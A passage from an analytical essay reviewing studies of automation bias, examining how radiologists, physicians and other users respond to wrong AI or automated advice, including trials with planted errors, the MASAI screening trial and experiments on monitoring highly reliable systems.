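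The inexperienced readers departed from about 20% of the AI's right suggestions and gave the right rating in about 20% of the cases where its suggestion was wrong. They evidently used their own judgment, but it may hardly have helped them tell good suggestions from bad. The very experienced readers did better, departing from 18% of the right suggestions and at least 45% of the wrong ones. In a passage quoted in Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*, Dratsch and colleagues worry that radiologists who trust an AI will start "mindlessly following" its results. That doesn't quite describe what happened here, since readers who copied every suggestion would have accepted all the right ones and corrected none of the wrong ones.

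The opening run of ten correct suggestions gave readers good reason to trust the later ones. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a success rate from a short record, adds one success and one failure before taking the proportion, so ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or 92%. An AI that was wrong 30% of the time would produce such a run less than 3% of the time. Readers who took the run as typical would have expected about three errors in the next 40 cases, but there were 12.

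The inexperienced readers rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two. Anyone who believes this should usually follow the AI. The very experienced readers are harder to excuse, because they had the skill to notice that something was wrong. But every reader went through the opening run, so nobody knows how much of the effect it caused.

### What the missing baseline hides

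According to Diagnostic Imaging, Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they did not compare reading with the AI to reading without it. We can therefore calculate the break-even error share only by assuming how accurate readers would have been without the AI. For example, if inexperienced readers would have been right 70% of the time by themselves, the break-even share is (79.7 − 70) / (79.7 − 19.8), or 16%.

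| Assumed accuracy without the AI | Break-even, inexperienced readers | Break-even, very experienced readers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 60% | 33% | 61% |
| 70% | 16% | 33% |
| 75% | 8% | 20% |

At the experiment's error share of 30%, the suggestions therefore helped inexperienced readers if their unaided accuracy was 60% and harmed them if it was 70%. Both are plausible for people with five months' experience. (The calculation assumes that the cases with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others.)

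In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without an AI, so their ratings without it provide a baseline. In some scans, the AI reported an aneurysm that was not there. The table shows how often readers still rated these scans as unremarkable.

| Readers | Without the AI | With the AI's false finding |
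|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The very experienced readers suspected something in 37% of ratings with the AI, but they were just as suspicious without it. Without this baseline, the researchers might have blamed the AI for those suspicions. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, so the AI could still have a modest effect on experts. For inexperienced readers, comparison with the baseline confirms that the false findings did harm.

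Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without it and 39% with it. Readers could evidently find many of these cancers unaided, and the drop is far larger than the roughly two points in the main trial of the older prompting software. The study is small, and its researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but this time the comparison with unaided reading strengthens the case against the AI.

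### Doctors and a language model

A radiologist can compare a suggested rating with the image, but a doctor who gets a diagnosis in fluent prose from a language model may need nearly as much thought to check it as to reach one herself. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi at the Lahore University of Management Sciences, tested how well doctors check such diagnoses. It ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025.

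The 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half saw the recommendations unmodified, and the other half saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. According to the trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but serious, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

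The doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically, so they knew that language models make mistakes. The registration doesn't mention any warning about errors in these cases. An earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), put the number of flawed cases in a hidden field, and the cases came in random order so that doctors wouldn't spot a pattern.

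| Outcome | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If each error affected only the case it appeared in, and the flawed cases were as difficult as the others, doctors scored about 62% on the flawed cases (2 × 73.3 − 84.9), 23 points below the score with unmodified advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors did not affect the rest, they lowered the scores of those who consulted it by about 33 points on each flawed case.

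The critics' measurement claim applies more directly to this trial than to the mammogram experiment. Dratsch and colleagues report accuracy separately for right and wrong suggestions, but the Pakistani trial's result is an average over both, so it depends on how many errors the researchers planted. If they had planted an error in every case, the unadjusted gap between the groups would have been about 23 points instead of 11.6. If they had planted an error in one case out of fifty, it would have been about half a point.

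Calling the gap automation bias is also a problem, because even a perfectly rational doctor who gives a model's advice some weight will do worse when half of it is false. The registration treats a larger gap as a sign of stronger bias, so a doctor who never looked at the advice would show no gap and count as unbiased, however poor her diagnoses were.

It would help to know how the doctors would have done without AI advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial in Pakistan that planted no errors, did include a group without it. Doctors with conventional sources scored 42.6%, while those who could also use a language model scored 71.4%. However, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a similar trial with 50 physicians, found hardly any benefit. According to Sánchez, their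 median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. These physicians evidently failed to use much good advice, which is the opposite of what people usually mean by automation bias.

The rate of planted errors that would cancel the benefit of access to the model depends heavily on which trial's estimate of that benefit one uses. If access adds two points, as in Goh's trial, and each flawed recommendation takes away 23, errors in 9% of cases cancel the benefit. If access adds 27.5 points, the adjusted figure from the earlier Pakistani trial, even errors in every case would not cancel it. The second result is hard to believe because it means that doctors do better with false advice than with none. The trials probably differ too much in their cases and scoring for this comparison. The April 2025 plan for the trial with planted errors awarded up to two points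 for the top diagnosis, but MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a later record, gives up to 18.

The earlier Pakistani trial also bears on the idea that relying on a machine saves effort. Doctors with the model took 604 seconds per case and those without it took 635, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If doctors used the model as a shortcut, it saved them little time.

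Doctors may respond to wrong advice from people much as they do to wrong advice from AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers attributed the same wrong advice either to an AI or to a human expert, and physicians' accuracy suffered to a similar extent. The flight task lacked this comparison. The result suggests that at least some of what researchers call automation bias is a general difficulty with taking advice.

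### A traffic light for bad advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tried to help doctors recognise the errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and a coloured signal for each recommendation. The signal was based on confidence ratings from three language models, according to the registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. It was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

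The group with the extra information scored 7.6 points higher (95% range 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the information's two parts, but the coloured signal seems the more likely cause. Unless ChatGPT's usual accuracy is close to 50%, the first part made the advice look more reliable than it was in this experiment, whereas the signal showed doctors which recommendations to doubt. The result fits the ecological approach rather well. A doctor who reconsiders because of a red light is still relying on an automated cue, and people made better decisions when they had this cue to show where the advice was likely to be wrong.

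The signal may work less well on natural errors than on planted ones. One of the three models that judged the advice was GPT-5.1, and a model may be more confident in a mistake it made itself than in one a researcher wrote into the text. Other models may share some natural errors if they were trained on similar data.

### The same behaviour with fewer errors

The table shows what the mammogram experiment and the 2025 trial imply if the AI is wrong in a different share of cases. It assumes that people's behaviour stays the same, so they follow a wrong suggestion just as often when wrong suggestions are rare. The last column is for a radiologist who simply copies the AI.

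| Share of wrong advice | Inexperienced radiologists | Moderately experienced | Very experienced | Doctors' reasoning score | Copying every rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 61.7% | 64.4% | 71.3% | 77.9% | 70% |
| 10% | 73.7% | 75.7% | 78.6% | 82.6% | 90% |
| 2% | 78.5% | 80.2% | 81.6% | 84.4% | 98% |

This experiment is famous for showing too much reliance on AI, but it also contains evidence of too little. When the AI is wrong in 30% of cases, only the very experienced radiologists do better than someone who copies its every rating, and only slightly. At 10% or less, all three groups would do better by copying. If the AI were wrong in 2% of cases, inexperienced readers would lose 1.6 points through mistakes on the cases it got wrong and 19.9 by departing from its correct suggestions.

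However, this does not justify copying the AI's ratings in practice. Some BI-RADS categories lead to the same follow-up, so departing from the right rating may do no harm, while accepting one bad suggestion could delay a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists may also follow the AI more often if they seldom see it fail. They would then catch fewer of its errors but also reject fewer of its correct suggestions. With errors in only 2% of cases, the benefit of rejecting fewer correct suggestions would probably outweigh the harm of missing more errors, so the table's figures for radiologists at 2% may be too low.

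### How often real systems are wrong

Sánchez writes that 12 errors in 40 cases far exceeds the error rate of systems in clinical use. He doesn't give that rate for mammography, but some of his other examples allow a comparison. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients, an AI that screens for eye disease without a specialist caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without the disease, so its overall error rate was between 9% and 13%.

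Another of his examples, the Epic Sepsis Model, did much worse. It warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone independent had evaluated it. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed 67% of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. These figures imply that the model was wrong about roughly 20% of all stays, whereas a model that never raised an alert would have been wrong only in the 6% to 7% of stays where sepsis occurred.

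The error rate an experiment should reproduce depends on its question, as with the fire alarm. For a study of how nurses respond to alerts, that rate is 88%, so planting errors in only half the alerts would make the model look too accurate. The critics are therefore wrong to assume that planted errors always outnumber real ones.

Serious mistakes in half of cases seems too high a rate for language models. GPT-4 scored 92% on Goh's cases, and the model in the earlier Pakistani trial scored 11.5 points more than the doctors who used it. These scores measure reasoning, not the share of cases with errors, but they are hard to reconcile with such a high rate. Real patients may well be harder for a model than written cases. Even so, the claim in the 2025 trial's registration that it will provide insights "directly applicable to real clinical workflows" goes too far.

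Planted errors can also fall on easier cases than natural ones. The older mammogram trial showed that software often misses cancers that people would have missed anyway. When a researcher plants a wrong answer in an easy case, it misleads people who would probably have been right without it. Natural errors do less damage if they fall mostly on hard cases, because people would often have got those cases wrong anyway. The harm from wrong advice in these experiments is then greater than the harm from the AI's own mistakes, even after correcting for how often those mistakes occur.

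### Screening 106,000 women

A field trial avoids both problems, because the AI makes its own errors on ordinary patients. The largest one on mammograms is MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Sánchez summarises its results:

| Result | With AI | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
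| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. The second row is particularly relevant to automation bias. If the AI had led radiologists to overlook many cancers they would otherwise have found, more should have come to light before the next screening. Slightly fewer did, about 82 with AI compared with 93 without it. The difference could be due to chance, and the results are compatible with a rate up to 18% higher with AI.

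MASAI is good evidence for the policy claim, at least for one AI system in one national programme. It didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the additional cancers would never have caused harm. It also compares two ways of organising screening, so it provides little evidence about individual radiologists, who may have made some mistakes by following the AI even though the system as a whole found more cancers. To learn how radiologists respond when the AI is wrong, researchers would have to examine those cases separately and know what each radiologist would have decided alone.

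People's unaided performance can change once they get used to an AI. Sánchez describes a Polish study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas (growths that can become cancer). In examinations without AI, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their centres introduced it and 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The study had no control group, so the doctors may have seen different kinds of patients in the two periods. But if the doctors did lose skill, comparing their performance with AI to their current performance without it would exaggerate the AI's benefit, because some of the improvement would only make up for the skill they lost through using it.

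### The case for planting errors

Planting errors is practical because it lets experimenters study wrong advice with far fewer cases. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists each read 40 mammograms after the opening ten, and 12 of the 40 came with a wrong suggestion, which gave 324 ratings of wrong suggestions. With an AI that was wrong 2% of the time, each radiologist would have had to read 600 mammograms to see 12 errors. In MASAI, only about 175 cancers appeared between screenings among nearly 106,000 women. Researchers also can't deliberately give doctors false advice about real patients, so the only ethical way to control which errors doctors see is an experiment that doesn't affect anyone's care.

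Such an experiment can measure how people respond to wrong advice, or which way of presenting advice leads to fewer mistakes, without estimating net harm. In the first experiment in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), by Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 150 people judged whether defendants were guilty, with a supposed AI that was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. Agudo and colleagues wanted to know whether people do better if they commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. They write that they did not aim to test whether people are more or less accurate than automated systems. An error rate of one third doesn't undermine such a comparison, because both groups face the same errors.

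They withheld the error share from participants because officials who use such systems don't usually know it either. Their example is RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk reoffend, yet officials reportedly disagree with it just 3.2% of the time. People who trust an AI too much in a laboratory may therefore behave much like some real users.

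This defence applies to the finding that inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating in only 20% of cases when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but not to the inference that they would be better off without AI, which Dratsch and colleagues don't draw. The 2025 Pakistani trial is harder to defend, because the researchers present the gap between its groups as a measure of bias and claim that the trial is directly relevant to clinical work. Adding a third group of only 22 doctors, given the same six cases without AI, would have supported a stronger conclusion by showing how much doctors gained from sound advice and whether flawed advice left them worse off than no advice.

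## What people do when an aid fails rarely or changes in reliability

Results from experiments with many planted errors carry over to ordinary use only if people respond to rare errors as they do to frequent ones. The estimates for lower error shares in the flight task and the mammogram experiment depend on this assumption. Critics who defend reliance also assume that people rely less on an aid when it gets worse. If people don't, the rule they follow in using the aid suits a reliable one only by luck. People probably do miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, though this weakens the critics' case less than one might expect. The evidence on whether people adjust to an aid's reliability is mixed.

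### The chance of a miss and the number of misses

Suppose one aid fails in 60 of 1,000 events, and its users miss 40% of the failures. A better aid fails in only 10 events, but its users have stopped watching closely and miss 70%. (The numbers are for illustration.)

| | Failures per 1,000 events | Share missed | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse aid | 60 | 40% | 24 |
| Better aid | 10 | 70% | 7 |

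Each failure of the better aid is more likely to escape notice, but its users miss 17 fewer failures in total. Even if they never looked, they would miss only 10. In general,

failures missed = number of events × error share × share of failures missed

People can't miss more than 100% of an aid's failures, so those who start out missing 40% can become at most 2.5 times as likely to miss one. If the failure rate falls by more than a factor of 2.5, the total number of missed failures must also fall, however careless people get.

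This limits how far wrong the flight-task estimates can be. Even if the students caught none of the aid's errors, their gain from it would fall only from 12.1 to 11.6 correct responses per 100 events at an error share of 1%, and from 9.5 to 7.1 at 5%. The break-even error share would drop from about 20% to 11%, still far above that of a very reliable aid.

The assumption matters more when failures are serious. If the aid fails on 1% of events, it is worth having unless a mistake on one of those events does at least about 24 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary event. If the students caught none of the aid's errors, the limit would be about 13 times. The harm from an unnoticed engine fire would surely exceed both limits.

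### Waiting for a single failure

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people detected far fewer failures when the reliability was constant. But when monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very well whether or not the reliability varied. Evidently they could see the failures but missed them when they were busy with other tasks. Paying less attention to the constant system may be reasonable, since a system with a steady record needs less watching than one that may get worse at any moment. However, this comparison does not test how the rarity of failures affects detection.

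In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. More people noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, both when they had a simple task and when they had several complex tasks at once. People with a single complex task noticed it equally well in both periods.

Boredom in the simple task and competing demands in the combined one seem to explain the decline better than learning does. Twenty minutes without a failure are evidence that failures are rare, but people with the single complex task had the same evidence and did not get worse. Because each person faced only one failure, we also can't tell from the experiment whether some people always watch carefully or everyone does so some of the time.

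Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, varied how reliable the system was. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. The more reliable the system was, the more people trusted it and the worse they monitored it. Their monitoring also got worse with experience over three sessions and when the displays were more demanding. These results are direct evidence that behaviour changes as failures become rarer, and they suggest that experiments with many planted errors understate the chance of missing any given error in ordinary use.

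Bailey and Scerbo conclude that realistic levels of reliability "severely impaired" people's ability to monitor. "Impaired" may be the wrong word, because these people also had to fly an aircraft. If they flew better by looking at the displays less, they may have made good use of their attention.

In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi and colleagues (2023) had 73 people watch three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two mistakes, a missed target and a false alarm. About a third of participants noticed the missed target, and about two thirds noticed the false alarm. Trust in the system rose among people who overlooked the failures and fell among those who noticed them.

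Unnoticed failures distort what people learn about an aid, as phantom memory did for the pilots. Suppose the users in the table above count only the failures they notice. Users of the worse aid notice 36 of 60 and conclude that it fails in 3.6% of events. Users of the better aid notice 3 of 10 and conclude that it fails in 0.3%. The better aid fails a sixth as often as the worse one but appears to fail a twelfth as often. If its users reduce their checks to match the apparent rate, they will check too little and notice even fewer failures. Manzey and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which people check less, suffer no visible harm and therefore check less still.

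### Rare targets in visual search

People also miss rare things when no machine is helping them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for targets in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% of the images did, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. These rates imply that the total number of misses again falls when targets are rare, from 35 per 1,000 images to 3.

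Part of this effect is what a sensible searcher would do. To keep the total cost of her mistakes as low as possible, she should report a target only if the evidence favours it by more than the following ratio, where *p* is the share of images that contain a target:

(1 − *p*) / *p* × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the ratio is 1 to 1 when half the images contain a target, but 99 to 1 when only 1% do. She should therefore dismiss faint signs that she would have reported if targets were common, and she will miss a larger share of the targets even with perfect attention. But if missing a rare target is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio is 1 to 1 again, and she should report those faint signs. We can't tell from the miss rate alone whether people have adapted or become careless, because we also need to know how bad each mistake is.

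The effect may also apply to the flight task. The unaided students had to find about 100 events for themselves, while the aided students had to find only the six that their aid missed. The events were the same, but unannounced events were rare for the aided students. Some of their omission errors may therefore come from a general difficulty with rare events rather than a special attitude to computers. Automation itself makes such events rare, but if rarity causes the errors, a person watching for rare failures by a human assistant might miss just as many.

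### After the aid has failed once

The life-support experiments by Manzey and colleagues show what people do after seeing an aid fail, and they allow another estimate of the break-even error share. In the first experiment, students with an aid got about 100% of the diagnoses right while the aid was right, compared with about 91% for students without one. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave its only wrong one. Of the 42 aided students, 24 (57%) avoided its mistake, while 13 of the 14 unaided students (93%) diagnosed the same fault correctly.

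break-even error share = 9 / (9 + 36) = 20%

This matches the figure for the flight task, partly by luck, because the unaided group was so small. The aid was actually wrong one time in 19, or about 5%, so its users did better overall despite the famous mistake.

For the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues divided 88 students into four groups of 22. For half the students, the aid began with a wrong diagnosis. The aid then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows how many students followed this final diagnosis.

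| Correct diagnoses just before the last mistake | Aid had not failed before | Aid had failed once before |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Altogether, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen it fail. A gap this large would arise by chance slightly less than one time in twenty. Among the students who had seen a failure, 95% avoided the mistake, which is as good as the unaided students' performance in the first experiment. A single early failure may therefore have removed nearly all the harm of a wrong diagnosis.

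The researchers had already warned every student that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. Seeing it fail still led them to check more. Students who had seen a failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed for a full check, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. Manzey and colleagues report a similar pattern in two studies that Bahner and colleagues published in 2008. People tended to check less if they had never seen the aid fail, for example in training, and 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one study and 75% in the other.

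A person who adapts to an aid's record should also trust it more and check it less as successes accumulate. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next diagnosis is wrong is 1 in 7 after five correct diagnoses in a row and 1 in 22 after twenty. The students' trust followed the record, falling sharply after the early failure and taking about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But students who had seen a failure went on checking nearly everything even after their trust had returned.

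This may not be an overreaction, since a check took only a few clicks and the system was supposed to keep people alive. It also shows that a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for a record of what people look at.

The experiment provides no evidence that people miss more errors when errors are rarer. Students who had seen no earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis less often after 20 correct ones than after 5, though this difference could easily be due to chance. But the aid's error rate ranged only from about 5% to 29%, and the longest session lasted about two hours. Someone who has used an aid for years without seeing it fail may behave quite differently.

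### Whether reliance follows reliability

Someone who can't tell when an aid is likely to be wrong should follow it every time if it is better than her own judgment, and otherwise ignore it. In *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues describe a widely accepted norm that people should follow an aid that is right 80% of the time in around 80% of cases. She would do worse under that norm than by always following the aid. In a choice between two options, following it in a random 80% of cases and choosing the other option in the rest gives the right answer only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while always following it gives 80%. Following it some of the time makes sense only if she can tell to some extent when it is wrong.

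In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had 193 people choose which of two uninhabited vehicles should carry out each of 120 missions. An aid recommended one and displayed its reasons, and participants learned after each mission whether the recommendation had been right. The aid was reliable on 65% of missions for half the participants and on 90% for the other half. The researchers described it in words as either "only reasonably reliable" or "highly reliable" but imperfect.

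People trusted the better aid more (3.1 against 2.3 on a five-point scale) and made correct decisions faster with it (14.3 seconds against 17.2). They were also more likely to accept a correct recommendation and judge the information behind it correctly (93% against 88%). An adaptive rule predicts all of these differences.

The results for wrong recommendations are less clear. When the display showed in detail how the aid had reached its scores, people rejected 76% of the wrong recommendations from the less reliable aid but only 65% of those from the more reliable one. With a less detailed display, reliability made no significant difference. Gegoff and colleagues infer that people given the details examined them less closely when the aid was more reliable. This is plausible, but the difference between the two displays was itself not significant, so the detail may not have mattered.

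These figures also show the difference between the chance of a miss and the number of misses. If every failure of the aid had produced a wrong recommendation, people with the detailed display would have accepted 8.4 wrong recommendations per 100 missions from the worse aid and 3.5 from the better one. The real numbers were lower because the aid sometimes recommended the right vehicle despite faulty information. Gegoff and colleagues had no unaided group, so we can't tell whether people would have done better without the worse aid.

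Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, compared people with and without aids. Students sorted shapes into circles and ellipses, sometimes with a suggestion from an on-screen character. One character was right 82% of the time and another 50%, no better than chance. In the first experiment, each student worked with one character for a 400-trial session. Wrong suggestions from the better character lowered accuracy, but those from the worse one had no detectable effect.

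People had evidently learned to ignore useless advice. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate by Wickens and Dixon that aids begin to do more harm than good when their reliability falls below about 70 to 75%. The worse character's reliability was far below this, but it only slowed people down and didn't significantly reduce their accuracy. The error rate at which an aid starts to do more harm than good therefore depends partly on how easily people can ignore the aid, and it may be higher once they have learned that the aid is unreliable.

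In the second experiment, trials with each character and trials without help came in random order. Right suggestions still helped and wrong ones still hurt, but Zhang and colleagues no longer report that wrong suggestions hurt more when they came from the better character. They conclude that reliability had lost its effect, although students were more accurate on difficult shapes with the better character. Both results make sense if students treated the characters alike, because the better one would still have given them more right suggestions. The switching may have made it too hard to keep track of how reliable each character was. People who work with several alarms at once have a similar problem.

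Zhang and colleagues also excluded four of the 36 students from the first experiment because they were right less than half the time when the better character gave wrong suggestions on difficult shapes. The researchers took this as a sign that the students weren't engaging with the task. But students who relied heavily on the character would be expected to do badly on these trials too, so the exclusion may have removed some of the behaviour under study.

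People's beliefs about an aid's reliability don't always match its record. Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which Barg-Walkow and Rogers told three groups that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, when it was 75% reliable for all of them. The groups told 60% and 75% underestimated its reliability, as the students in the flight task did with their aid. The group told 90% came closest to the truth. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study by Merritt and others, who found no evidence that people who updated their beliefs about an aid performed better or caught more of its failures.

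### Paying to use a fallible AI

An AI that generates text or images poses a further problem, because its record on one task may be a poor guide to its performance on the next. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured how much people would pay for such an AI's help. Their 577 participants first watched an AI tool make ten attempts at drawing diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The rules gave them an incentive to bid what they thought that chance was worth.

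If the participants had known nothing except the ten attempts, Laplace's rule would give the values in the middle column.

| Failures in ten attempts | Value of a chance at 50 cents | Mean bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 33 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

People bid less for a worse tool, but their bids fell by only 6 cents when the value fell by 17. They undervalued the best tool the most, which is the opposite of over-reliance. They had to write their own instructions for the tool, and may have bid low because they disliked the effort, doubted their skill or wanted to avoid risk. The small drop in bids could be a failure to adjust or an effect of earlier experience, since participants had probably used such tools before. The bids fell about as much as they should for someone whose earlier experience counted for as much as 23 more attempts, which isn't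 an unreasonable weight for people who have used AI for years.

Anthis and colleagues also expected people to lose more confidence when the tool failed on simple diagrams than on complex ones. The mean bids were 23 and 25 cents respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment measured only whether people wanted to use the tool, not whether those who had seen more failures would check its work more carefully.

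### An AI that keeps diagnosing dengue

People may respond to the pattern of an AI's errors as well as their number. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people in Britain to decide from lists of symptoms whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The participants gave an answer, saw an AI's diagnosis and could then change their answer. They worked with two AIs, one trained on equal numbers of patients with each disease and the other on data in which about 90% of the patients had dengue, so this one diagnosed dengue too often.

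On new cases, the AIs were right 82% and 73% of the time. The researchers then chose 30 right and 30 wrong diagnoses from each, so both appeared equally accurate to participants.

| | Balanced AI | AI that favoured dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's right answer after a wrong first answer | 55% | 12% |
| Kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong | 58% | 75% |

People relied much less on the AI that favoured dengue, whether it was right or wrong. This helped them avoid some of its mistakes, but they lost most of the benefit of its correct advice. The two AIs were right equally often in the experiment, so this change in reliance didn't reflect a difference in accuracy.

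The participants still had a good reason to doubt the AI's dengue diagnoses, because the researchers had told them that colds were extremely common and that only six people had reportedly caught dengue in Europe. A European doctor who ignored an AI that kept diagnosing dengue would nearly always be right. But the three diseases appeared about equally often in the balanced AI's cases, and dengue appeared even more often in the other AI's cases. Participants who took the stated frequencies seriously therefore scored lower, much as the German students did when a quizmaster picked the exceptions to their football cue.

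Von Felten and colleagues also found that people who worked with the AI that favoured dengue began to choose dengue more often even before they saw its advice on a case. The researchers interpret this as the AI's bias reinforcing a human one. The participants may instead have concluded from the AI's earlier diagnoses that dengue was common among these patients, which it was. An experiment in which the diseases were as common as the instructions claimed could separate these explanations.

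### Over-reliance as base-rate neglect

The base rate of a disease is how common it is before one looks at any evidence about a particular patient. Kahneman and Tversky found that people often give base rates too little weight. Mikhaylova and colleagues propose that over-reliance on AI is a case of this. On their account, a user takes the AI's suggestion as evidence and neglects how likely the suggested conclusion was to begin with. The correct probability follows from Bayes' rule:

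probability after an alert = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Recall is the share of people with a disease whom an AI flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of healthy people it flags. Suppose an AI has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and 10 of 1,000 people have the disease. The AI flags 9 of those 10, but also 99 of the 990 healthy people. Only 9 of the 108 people it flags are ill, or about 8%. A user who confuses recall with the probability that a flagged person is ill will think that probability is 90%.

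Mikhaylova and colleagues designed an interface to prevent this confusion. The user first gives her own answer and estimates how probable it is. She then sees the AI's prediction with its recall and false-positive rate, and finally the probability that follows from Bayes' rule. A slider shows her how this probability changes with her initial estimate. The researchers present the interface as a prototype and report no experiment with it, so we don't yet know whether it helps. Von Felten and colleagues don't test the account either, because they measured base-rate neglect by how often people chose each disease and didn't check whether people confused an AI's recall with the probability that its advice was right.

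The account could explain some commission errors, but it doesn't easily explain omission errors. In the example, only 1 of the 892 people whom the AI doesn't flag is ill. A user who ignored the base rate and treated illness and health as equally likely would put the chance of illness in an unflagged person at 10%, when it is about 0.1%. She would therefore trust the AI too little when it doesn't flag someone, and check too much. People who fail to notice what an aid has missed make the opposite mistake. The low-prevalence effect also suggests that people who learn from experience how rare something is take its rarity into account, sometimes more than they should.

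The ecological approach could reconcile these findings. A user who remembers how often the AI's alerts have been right in her own clinic is estimating their cue validity, which is 9 in 108 here. That figure already includes the base rate, so she doesn't need Bayes' rule. The confusion should arise mainly when people rely on a published recall instead of a record from their own work. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups an AI with the same recall and false-positive rate but varying the base rate between the groups. Within each group, some people would learn from feedback while others would only read the statistics.

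### Which changes are adaptive

People who ignored a useless aid after a session with it, or kept checking after an aid had failed, behaved as an adaptive rule requires. In both cases, they had clear feedback about one aid at a time. In the vehicle experiment, people accepted good advice faster and more accurately, which also supports such a rule. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that people simply trust whatever a computer displays.

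When students worked with two characters in random order, they had the same feedback but seem not to have used it to tell the characters apart, which limits the critics' defence. The dengue experiment suggests that people can notice that an AI's advice is lopsided and still not know which parts to keep, which is a more awkward limit. Bids for a worse AI tool fell modestly, but whether that response was sluggish depends on what the bidders already knew.

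The studies of rare failures can't distinguish adaptation from lapses of attention, because both explanations predict that people will look less and miss a larger share of failures as an aid improves. The explanations differ in what they predict people will do with the attention they save, and how people will respond when a failure would have worse consequences. A pilot who has adapted should fly better when she spends less time on the displays, and should watch them more closely when they monitor an engine than a cabin light. If she does neither, her behaviour shouldn't be called adaptation, even if she misses fewer failures in total than she would with a worse aid.

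## The trust-your-doctor rule and the conditions for sound trust

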